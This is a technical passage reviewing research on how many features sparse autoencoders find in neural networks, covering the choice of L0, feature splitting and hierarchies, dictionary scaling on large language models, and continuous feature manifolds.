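If combinations appear because too few of the SAE's latents are active, allowing the right number may fix the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that each SAE has a correct L0 and that researchers are wrong to treat it as a matter of preference. Most of their SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty and instead keep only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so that the average number kept per input equals a chosen value.

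Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment uses five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned the features perfectly. They then started an SAE from the perfect solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When they made the correlations negative, this component was negative. The SAE had the correct number of latents throughout, but with the low L0, four of them no longer matched a feature.

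A larger version has 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it again learned the true features. At 18 it still learned many of them, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to five active latents per input, so a researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error at that sparsity would reject the true one.

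To find the correct L0 when the features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how strongly activation vectors project onto the directions of latents that should be unrelated to them. Most latents' directions should be nearly perpendicular to a typical activation vector if each latent matches one feature, but many will overlap with it if the latents are mixtures of features. They take a batch of activation vectors, subtract the decoder's constant from each, project each one onto every latent's direction, and sort all the projections from largest to smallest. The score is the projection at position n × batch size in this list, where n is well above any plausible L0 and at most about half the number of latents. With 50 latents, 1,000 activation vectors and n = 18, the score is the 18,000th largest of 50,000 projections. They choose the L0 with the lowest score, which on the synthetic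 data was the true value, 11, for both n = 12 and n = 18.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU SAEs on synthetic data. These SAEs use a sparsity penalty and learn a separate firing threshold for each latent. The SAEs' L0 settled near 11 over a wide range of λ, so a researcher who didn't know the right penalty could still have found the right sparsity.

However, these data are easier to analyze than real activations because all 50 features are perpendicular. There is no superposition, so the rank of the data alone would give the number of features. With superposition, even a perfect dictionary has directions that overlap with unrelated inputs, and the lowest score may not fall at the true L0.

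The results are less clear on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama, the score had a clear minimum. For one layer of Gemma, it rose steeply at low L0 but was almost flat above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat stretch. In both cases the curve bent at an L0 of about 200. SAEs near the bend also did best on a separate test, which measures how well a few latents can predict a labelled property of a text, across more than 100 tasks. This test doesn't use the score, so the agreement is decent evidence that something goes wrong at lower L0. In a different layer of Gemma, layer 12, the best L0 for BatchTopK was between 200 and 250. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which is much too low by this measure.

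Even so, there may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, most of the projections in layer 12 were closer to zero than at 200, which suggests purer latents, but a new group of very large projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. They don't consider their score a perfect guide.

Song and colleagues also varied sparsity on synthetic data. They generated vectors from 40 known directions, with eight active at a time, and trained SAEs with the correct width of 40, allowing between two and 16 active latents. Recovery of the true directions was best at eight and fell sharply below that and gradually above it, so they recommend erring high, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5. The result agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, but the setup is strange for this purpose because the vectors had only eight dimensions. Almost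 any eight directions can rebuild any vector in eight dimensions if negative amounts are allowed. Such data fail the spark condition, so the peak at eight is weaker evidence than it looks.

For real models, Song and colleagues suggest choosing the sparsity at which retrained SAEs agree best. They tried this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B too, with 65,536 latents and L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Agreement was highest at 80, both for BatchTopK SAEs and for SAEs that fix the number of active latents on every input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's score had pointed to 200 to 250 for the same layer. The two studies used SAEs of different widths, and neither measure directly tests whether latents match features, so one of the two values could still be right. But if the correct L0 depends only on the layer, at least one of these methods fails to find it.

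### Whether a correct L0 would also fix the width

In theory, a researcher who knew the correct L0 could find the true number of features by narrowing the dictionary until reconstruction failed. Under Garfinkle and Hillar's assumptions, the smallest width that still worked would be that number.

Knowing the correct L0 doesn't by itself rule out a dictionary that is too wide. For the coloured shapes, the correct L0 is 2 if we count colours and shapes as the features. But an SAE that may use up to two latents per input can still reconstruct every input with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, or with any mixture of latents for combinations and latents for single colours or shapes. Allowing two latents removes the incentive to combine colour and shape, but if the SAE has enough latents, it has no incentive to separate them either.

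L0 also gives very little information about rare features. The true L0 is the sum of the features' frequencies, so an L0 of 11 could come from 50 features that each occur on 22% of inputs or from 1,100 that each occur on 1%. Adding a million features that each occur once in ten million inputs would raise L0 by only 0.1. No measurement of L0 on a language model is precise enough to detect that increase, even though the added features could multiply the count many times over. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for SAEs, has 16,384 features and an L0 of 34.

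Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 Small, using the same λ for each. From 3,072 latents to 98,304, L0 stayed between 42 and 44, while the reconstruction error fell with every doubling, from 1.89 to 1.14. So at a nearly constant L0, adding latents kept helping throughout this range. One could object that an L0 of 43 is too low for this model and that the extra latents are combinations of features. Testing that would require repeating the series at a higher L0 to see whether the error levels off.

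Even when L0 is set correctly, an SAE's latents may not match the true features, so counting them may not show how many features there are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on synthetic data with a true L0 of 20, using SAEs with 3,200 latents and the same L0. Three of the four SAE types, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. The fourth recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data, but in the other, all four types found only the most frequent features.

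All of these tests generate their data from a fixed set of sparse features, so a correct L0 exists by construction. But a loss can have a best dictionary for any data, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies these dictionaries without assuming that sparse features produced the data. A minimum in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's score on a real model is therefore only weak evidence that the model has a true L0. The evidence would be stronger if the minimum stayed at the same L0 as the dictionary widened, but their SAEs on language models all had 32,768 latents.

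## Broad and narrow concepts: how the count grows with the dictionary

A network that represents greyhounds may also represent dogs, mammals and animals, and even a complete description of the network would not determine which of these concepts to count. In practice, the choice depends partly on the width of the SAE, because wider SAEs tend to have latents for narrower concepts.

### Counting the concepts in a tree

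Suppose a network represents exactly eight kinds of animal, arranged in a tree. Animals divide into mammals and birds, mammals into dogs and cats, birds into owls and parrots, and each of these four into two kinds, such as greyhounds and corgis. A cut through the tree is a set of concepts that covers every kind exactly once. For example, "mammal" and "bird" form a cut, and so do "dog", "cat" and "bird".

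The cuts are easiest to count from the bottom. A single kind allows only one cut. We can keep "dog" whole or cut each of its halves separately, which gives 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 cuts. The same rule gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 cuts for "mammal" and 1 + 5 × 5 = 26 for "animal". Each of these 26 cuts contains between one and eight concepts, and nothing in the tree favours one cut over another. Halving every kind once more would raise the number of cuts to 677.

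If we count every concept in the tree, we no longer have to choose a level, and the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. In any tree where each division produces at least two branches, there are fewer broad concepts than kinds at the bottom, so the total is less than twice the number of kinds, however many levels there are. But the number of kinds can keep growing, and if each of the eight divides again, the total rises from 15 to 31.

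The count at fixed settings, meaning the least number of units that rebuilds the activations, may or may not include the broad concepts. Suppose each of the 15 concepts has its own direction, all linearly independent, and a greyhound's activation vector is always "animal" + "mammal" + "dog" + "greyhound", each at strength 1. Only eight different vectors occur, so eight latents can rebuild them all with one active at a time. The count is then eight, although the network has 15 directions. But if the strengths vary independently, for example because "dog" is stronger in a text about dogs in general, the vectors span 15 dimensions, and a dictionary needs at least 15 directions to rebuild them all exactly.

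A simple identity from Peng and colleagues shows why the data still don't fix the direction of a narrow concept. Let a parent concept have strength s and direction p, and let its child have strength t and direction c. For any positive number r,

sp + tc = (s + rt)p + t(c − rp).

The right-hand side has a different direction for the child, but the number of directions is the same, and each is active on the same inputs as before. So the number of concepts can be well defined even if the child's direction is not.

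### Feature splitting

When Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic widened the SAE on their one-layer model, they saw single concepts divide into several latents, which they called feature splitting. With 512 latents, the SAE had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more.

One of the three base64 latents fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Bricken and colleagues found, by decoding the strings, that the third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They weren't looking for this distinction, so it is less likely that they read it into the data. The narrower latents also affect the model's predictions differently. A latent for "the" in general mathematical prose makes next words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely, while a latent for "the" in machine learning does the same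 for "dataset" and "classifier". This is some evidence that the model itself represents these distinctions, though a latent that merely combined several features would have the same effects.

Some latents merge as well as split, so the latents do not form a tree. Two latents at one width can both contribute to a single narrower latent at the next. Bricken and colleagues linked two latents when a measure of how similarly they fire exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the diagram readable. A higher threshold would have removed some links. But Leask and colleagues also found merging on GPT-2 Small, where they compared the latents' directions instead of their firing patterns.

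Merging makes concepts harder to count because a concept can then have several parents, and there can be more than twice as many concepts as kinds. Eight kinds of animal can form 255 groups, including groups of one, and a network could in principle represent any of them. Some groups, such as pets or nocturnal hunters, would include some mammals and some birds.

The "true features" in Bricken and colleagues' conjecture are an idealised set that dictionary learning would return with a dictionary of unlimited size. They conjecture that the model stores similar features in tight clusters because those features should have similar effects. For example, features for full stops in different contexts should all predict a space followed by a capital letter.

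The conjecture also explains why narrow dictionaries contained latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents had looked like a bug, since the model can predict what usually follows a given token without using the layer. In wider dictionaries, the "P" latent split into many latents for "P" in particular contexts, which are more useful for the layer to represent.

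Bricken and colleagues remark that if this picture is right, finding the "correct number of features" matters less than it might seem, because a narrow dictionary still gives a useful summary. That is reasonable for someone who wants an overview of a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to show that a list of features is complete. The true features also can't simply be whatever an SAE returns as its width goes to infinity, because an SAE with no limit on its width can give every vector its own latent, a solution that *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) calls "structure-less". One needs a further reason to stop widening the dictionary at a particular size.

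Shi and colleagues describe data on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss (error plus penalty) than the best dictionary of two latents. A lower loss in a wider dictionary therefore does not prove that it has found more features.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect dictionary learning to be unstable for nested concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* finds that it is stable for features where switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. "Dog" and "greyhound" don't meet this condition, because switching off "dog" forces "greyhound" to zero.

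### New information or finer versions of the old

Widening a dictionary might add only finer versions of latents it already had, or it might add concepts that the narrower dictionary missed. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to tell these cases apart. They take a latent from a wider SAE, add it to a narrower one, and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the narrower SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information that the narrower SAE already represents, and they call it a reconstruction latent. A reconstruction latent can replace its counterparts in the narrower SAE.

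Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classify them by direction. On GPT-2 Small, they count a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrower SAE is below 0.7. When they doubled the width from 768 to 1,536, 657 of the wider SAE's latents (43%) were novel. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the same work but give the novel share as only one-third when the width doubles.

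One of the 657 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the narrower SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error exceeds the wider one's by 0.48 when this latent is inactive and by 0.77 when it is active. Averages over all 657 latents show a similar pattern.

Splitting seems to have been a minor part of the growth at this width. The narrower SAE has 768 latents and the wider one has 1,536, of which 879 have a close match in the narrower one. If these 879 represent the same concepts as the original 768, only 111 of the additional latents represent finer versions of old concepts, while 657 represent new ones.

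However, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs of the same width also differ when they start from different random seeds, so some of the 657 might be missing from the narrower SAE by chance and not because it was too narrow. Stitching latents between two SAEs of width 768 would show how many "novel" latents to expect without any widening. The number of novel latents also depends on the threshold, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small but 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B, after looking at which values best separated helpful latents from redundant ones.

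Alternating the two operations turned each SAE into the next larger one, going from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps. Adding the novel latents lowered the error and raised L0. Swapping in the reconstruction latents lowered the error further and, on average, lowered L0, because one finer latent can replace several broad ones. The same incentive to use fewer active latents produces "blue square" latents.

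### Dictionaries with millions of latents

If a model has a fixed list of features, a wide enough dictionary should run out of new ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic tried much wider dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column below is calculated from their widths and their rounded shares.

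| Width | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The width grew 32-fold but the number of live latents only about 11-fold, so the share of dead latents rose. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to revive many of them, and results on another model suggest that they were right. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead by the same definition. They started each encoder direction in line with its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. The number of live latents can therefore stop growing because of how the SAE is trained, even if the model has more features to find.

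Templeton and colleagues also looked for missing concepts. They gave the model the name of something, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a language model explain each one. A person then judged whether any explanation was specific to the thing named. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the widest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model has many more features than they had found.

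This conclusion assumes that each borough has a separate feature. Templeton and colleagues themselves point out that a model can represent something by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The model might represent the missing boroughs this way, in which case the list of features could be complete without them. A better test would check whether the broader latents that fire on a missing borough are enough to distinguish it from its neighbours.

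Some concepts split into more latents as the SAEs got wider, as Bricken and colleagues had described. The narrowest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the widest had eleven. The two wider SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart nearby in the narrowest. So on this model too, widening the SAE added both finer versions of existing concepts and new concepts, up to tens of millions of latents. How wide an SAE had to be before a concept got its own latent depended largely on how common the concept was in the text.

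Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as SAEs widen. Their SAEs have no sparsity penalty and keep exactly k active latents per input. They measure error relative to always guessing the average vector, so an error of 1 is no better than that guess. For n latents on GPT-4 with k fixed at 32, their fitted formula works out at roughly

error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20.

| Latents | Error from the formula, k = 32 |
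|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.25 |

Each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the remaining distance to 0.20, so removing half takes a dictionary about 70 times wider. The curve has no width at which new latents stop helping. If GPT-4 had exactly M features, we would expect a bend near M, but a very long list of ever rarer features could give the same smooth curve at every width below M. We can therefore infer from the formula that nobody has reached a width where new latents stop helping, but not whether such a width exists.

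Gao and colleagues suggest that the 0.20 limit may come from unstructured noise or from other kinds of structure in the activations. But the limit also depends on k. By their formula, it falls to about 0.16 when 512 latents may be active, so at least part of it comes from the choice of k and not from the model. The 0.20 is therefore not a clean boundary between features and noise.

Falling error is also weaker evidence than it looks. Gao and colleagues observe that a wider SAE passes on more information even when k stays the same, since choosing 32 latents out of a million conveys more than choosing 32 out of a thousand. Error would therefore fall somewhat even if the additional latents didn't match features. Comparing models is more informative. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error at k = 32. This fits the idea that larger models have more features,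 though it could also mean that 32 active latents describe a larger model less well.

### Whether any count levels off

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes tests on synthetic data with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 known features, using SAEs of 50 to 10,000 latents. SAEs with far too few latents represented pairs of features poorly. As the number of latents increased, performance improved sharply, generally at around the true number of features.

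*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. Its experiment used small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three simple tasks with four input bits each. The SAEs ranged from half as wide as the hidden layer to 16 times as wide. As the dictionary grew, the estimated number of features kept rising with a penalty weight of 0.01 but levelled off with weights of at least 0.1. A weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

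A well-defined count should plateau like this. In these networks, the tasks limit how many meaningful features there can be, so it is fair to call the continued growth at a low penalty spurious. For a language model, nobody knows the limit in advance. A researcher who raised the penalty until the count levelled off would have a stable number, but would still need to show that the penalty hadn't removed or combined real features.

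Results on large models have not shown such a plateau. In Leask and colleagues' work, error was still falling at 98,304 latents. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that, with 1.28 billion training tokens, each doubling of the dictionary adds two to three percentage points of explained variance. Each doubling also roughly doubled the number of distinct activation vectors needed before more variety stopped helping, and repeated passes over the same vectors did not make up for having too few. With half as many tokens, an SAE with about 128,000 latents explained 71.1% of the variance instead of 72.0%. Too little training can therefore make it look as if widening the dictionary further would help little.

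*ELROND* (2026) reports one of the few data series that track the number of latents in use rather than the error. The SAEs were trained on 50,000 gradient vectors from an image-generating diffusion model, all for the single concept "Monster", with 32 latents active per vector. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number that fired on at least one vector rose from 1,497 to 9,228, while their share of the dictionary fell from 73% to 14%.

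*ELROND* treats most of the added capacity as unused and chooses the narrowest SAE, which is sensible if the goal is efficiency. But the number of active latents did not level off over the widths tested. After the first doubling, each further doubling of the width multiplied it by 1.41 to 1.45, and the last factor was as large as the second. At that rate, the number grows roughly as the square root of the width, with no upper limit. The series covers one concept and a small set of data, so it's a poor guide to whole models, but it shows that a falling share of active latents can be misleading, because their number may still be growing steadily.

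Some dictionaries stop growing on their own. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents one that grows until the activations produce no new regions at a chosen resolution. On three layers of Gemma-2-2B and three kinds of text, it stopped every time, with between 42 and 89 regions. For computer code in layer 12, it stopped at 42 regions, but an earlier run with a different resolution setting had stopped at 30. The researcher chooses the resolution instead of the width, so the final count is the number of regions at that resolution, not the total number of features.

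### Keeping the broad concepts

If widening the dictionary removes broad latents, a count at any one width leaves out part of the tree of concepts. Part of the loss comes from feature absorption, in which a broad latent stops firing on cases that a narrower latent now covers. In a small model trained on children's stories, for example, a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once the dictionary was wide enough to include a latent for that name.

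Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to keep both broad and narrow latents. The researcher chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … up to the full width. The loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors when the SAE uses only the first m₁ latents, only the first m₂, and so on, plus a small term to prevent dead latents. The first latents must therefore reconstruct the input without the rest, which pushes them toward broad concepts.

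For example, let "pet", "dog" and "cat" have perpendicular directions of length one, and let the data consist of equal numbers of the vectors pet + dog and pet + cat. An ordinary SAE can reconstruct both vectors exactly with two latents, one for each sum, with only one active at a time. Neither latent fires on all pets. In a Matryoshka SAE with sizes of one and three, the first latent is also trained to reconstruct both vectors by itself. A "pet + dog" latent would leave an average squared error of 0.75, and a pure "pet" latent would leave 1. The best direction is 2 pet + dog + cat, which leaves 0.5. The other two latents can correct the remaining error, one toward dogs and one toward cats. The SAE now has one latent for all pets and one for each kind, although its "pet" direction contains some dog and some cat.

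Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data generated from a tree of features in 20 dimensions. In an ordinary SAE, parent latents did not fire when their children were active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost perfectly, and its parent latents fired whichever child was present. Both SAEs had as many latents as there were features, so the experiment shows that the method can find the right features when given their number. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones and fewer signs of combined concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

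Another design builds the levels into the SAE. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a small top-level SAE finds broad concepts, and each of its latents has its own lower-level SAE that runs only when that parent latent is active. For example, a "corgi" latent can fire only if the "dog" latent does. Other designs learn the links between parents and children during training. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) mentions one that produces a forest of features instead of a flat list.

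The design with a separate SAE for each parent draws on a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent a category such as "dog" with a parent feature, which indicates whether the concept is present, and a low-dimensional space in which the breeds are points of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or pyramid. This makes the relation between parent and child more precise, but it doesn't settle how many features there are. If three breeds are at the corners of a triangle, we could count four features (the parent and the three breeds), three (the parent and the two dimensions of the triangle's plane), or two (the parent and the whole plane).

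### Whether counting every level gives a stable number

In designs that impose a hierarchy, the researcher still chooses the total number of latents. A researcher who gives each of 1,000 top-level latents an SAE with ten latents of its own has allowed for 11,000 concepts before training begins. Bussmann and colleagues present the freedom to make Matryoshka SAEs arbitrarily large as an advantage, and for many uses it is, but it also means that the method does not determine how many features there are. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also does not guarantee the same features across runs or levels of sparsity.

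Peng and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may recover concepts at every level if they are large enough. They predict that splitting occurs at intermediate sizes, whereas the usual view, which *Tree SAE* (2026) repeats, is that more capacity makes splitting worse. With one latent available for a family of concepts such as pets, the SAE learns a broad "pet" latent. With two, it learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, so one latent again fires on all pets.

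They found examples of this in one of their two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2. At a width of 512, a single latent detected between 88% and 100% of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048, the most similar latent still detected all the "ah" words, but only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words. Those three groups now had their own latents. At 131,072, one latent again detected at least 93% of each group, and all four groups also had separate latents. In tests on letter prefixes, places and species, the SAEs recovered concepts at every level best, on average, at one of the two largest widths.

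As Peng and colleagues widened the SAEs, they also raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128. When they gave the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest, the parent no longer disappeared. Too tight a limit on active latents may therefore be the main cause of this kind of splitting, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument about L0.

The best evidence that counting every level could make sense comes from Peng and colleagues. In the widest SAE on the Gemini model, they found 114,762 pairs of parent and child latents, including a chain from "Food" to "Potatoes" to "Hash browns", even though they hadn't built any hierarchy into the SAE. They identified the pairs from correlations in firing, so the total depends on how strong a correlation they required. They tested only embedding models, and they suggest studying activations inside ordinary language models next.

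Even if the result holds more widely, the answer differs for broad and narrow concepts. As Peng and colleagues widened their SAEs, the number of broad latents stayed roughly the same while the number of narrow ones grew. By contrast, a standard clustering method only divided the data into ever smaller clusters. So the number of broad concepts, say those active on at least one input in a thousand, might level off as the dictionary grows. The total would still depend mostly on the narrowest concepts, whose number was still increasing at the greatest width Peng and colleagues tried.

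## Features that vary continuously

Many of the features discussed so far are either present or absent, like "blue square" or "greyhound". But hue varies continuously around a colour wheel, and a person can be any age. A network may represent such a property along a curve or surface in the space of activation vectors, which researchers call a feature manifold. Even for a circle, one of the simplest manifolds, the number of features depends on what counts as a feature. A circle is one feature if a feature can be a whole plane, two if features are directions that can have negative amounts, and three or more if the amounts can't be negative, as in an SAE.

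### Curves in language models

The best-known example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for multidimensional features by grouping SAE latents that point in similar directions. For each group, they rebuilt activation vectors from that group's latents alone and plotted the result. In one group from GPT-2 Small, the seven days lay in order around a circle. In other groups, the months and the years of the twentieth century also formed circles.

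They also tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. Engels and colleagues then moved the model's position on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of the activation vector at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

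Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar structure for age, temperature and colour in a middle layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue varies around the bowl and lightness is a second dimension. Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model by moving its activations in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next. The output probabilities changed smoothly on tasks such as naming a colour from its web code or describing a temperature in words.

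### How many latents a circle takes

Suppose a feature's activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and only one latent may be active at a time. If N latents have directions evenly spaced around the circle, the points hardest to approximate lie halfway between neighbouring directions, at an angle of π/N from each. Approximating a point by the best multiple of one direction leaves an error equal to the sine of the angle between them, so the largest error is sin(π/N). Keeping the error to at most 0.1 requires 32 latents, and keeping it to at most 0.01 requires 315. Covering a manifold with many latents, each active on a small part of it, is called tiling. The number of latents required grows without limit as the allowed error approaches zero.

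If two latents may be active at once, four latents are enough to reconstruct every point perfectly. They point along the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes, and a point at angle θ activates two of them, with strengths |cos θ| and |sin θ|. The average total activation, or L1 norm, is 4/π, about 1.27. If each point had its own latent pointing straight at it, the average would be 1. Three latents at 120 degrees to one another also reconstruct every point, but their average total activation is higher than with four.

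More generally, any N evenly spaced directions, with N at least three, are enough to rebuild every point on the circle exactly, using only the two directions nearest to it. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the two amounts averaged over the circle, is (N/π) × tan(π/N).

| Latents | Worst error with two active | Mean L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.654 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.013 |
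| 32 | 0 | 1.003 |

The sparsity penalty falls toward 1 with every added latent but never reaches it. Another latent would therefore always lower the penalty for an SAE that could compute these amounts, even though three latents already give a perfect reconstruction. The reductions soon become tiny, however, and in practice the SAE also has to represent other features with the same limited set of latents.

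Rotating all the latent directions together around a circle changes neither the error nor the average sparsity penalty, so SAEs trained from different seeds could learn a different direction for every latent and still fit the circle equally well.

### Features with more dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of the first calculation. Suppose a feature's activation vectors cover a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, or at least a patch of it. If at most k directions may be active at once, and k is smaller than d, then keeping the worst error below ε takes at least

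C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C doesn't depend on the error. The proof compares areas. Any k directions can only rebuild points close to the flat space that they span, which forms a thin band on the sphere. The band's share of the surface is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d − k). N directions offer at most about Nᵏ such bands, so Nᵏ has to grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(d − k) for the bands to cover the feature.

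The number of directions needed for a continuous feature depends heavily on how many may be active at once. For a circle with one direction active, the exponent is 1, so the bound grows tenfold when the allowed error shrinks tenfold, as in the calculation above. For an eight-dimensional feature with one direction active, the exponent is 7, and the same reduction in error multiplies the bound by ten million. With four active, the exponent is 1 again. With eight active, eight directions are enough for any allowed error if their amounts can be negative.

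Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the L1 penalty discourages an SAE from learning the smallest exact set of directions, even when it has enough active latents to do so. As with "blue square", one latent pointing straight at a vector incurs a smaller penalty than two perpendicular latents that add up to it. An SAE with a spare latent can therefore lower its loss by turning that latent toward the gap between the two, so the perpendicular pair is not the best solution. The same is true of the perpendicular axes of any feature with two or more dimensions.

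Dalili and Mahdavi argue that new latents keep filling gaps until every direction on the sphere is within an angle of about λ/t of some latent, which takes on the order of (t/λ)^(d − 1) latents. This would give the count a natural stopping point, though one that depends on λ. For the circle, however, the loss keeps falling past that point, because between any two neighbouring latents, however close, there are points that a new latent would represent with a lower loss. The expression is therefore better understood as a rough guide to where the gains become small.

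### Whether common curves crowd out rare features

If an SAE can always gain by adding tiles to a common curve, it may spend latents there that could have represented rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, built a simple model of this trade-off. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features,

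p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …,

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on that feature. Training amounts to dividing a fixed number of latents among the features so that this sum is as small as possible.

Both assumptions are false for real SAEs. Features in perpendicular subspaces could not be in superposition, and latents often mix features or absorb parts of them. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and make the assumptions for convenience.

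If every feature is either present or absent, one latent removes all the removable loss for a feature, and a second latent for the same feature is useless. An SAE with N latents then learns the N most common features. For a manifold, the loss may keep falling as latents are added. Michaud and colleagues assume that it falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents on the manifold, and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1 + α)). If β is small, the loss keeps falling slowly as latents are added to a manifold, and if α is large, rare features are so rare that learning them reduces the loss very little.

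When α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. Tiling uses up some latents, but a stable share still goes to new features. When β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)), so the share of latents that find new features shrinks toward zero as the SAE grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features.

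Those formulas assume that every feature is a manifold, but a single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold and all the others are simply present or absent, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller. Out of 100 million latents, about 97 million went to the manifold, and the SAE found only 3 million features. At this split, adding a latent to the manifold reduces the loss by about as much as learning another feature. If β is 0.05 and we measure frequency relative to the most common feature, the 97-millionth latent on the manifold reduces the loss by 0.05 × 97,000,000^(−1.05), and learning the feature of rank 3 million reduces it by 3,000,000^(−1.5). Both are about two ten-billionths.

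In this simulation, counting latents would overestimate the number of features more than thirtyfold. Almost all of the latents would be live, so the usual sign of an oversized dictionary, a growing share of dead latents, would be missing.

### What the encoder can compute

How much of this applies to real SAEs depends on how quickly the loss on a manifold stops falling as latents are added. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on artificial spheres. When all the points were at the same distance from the centre, the loss on high-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle.

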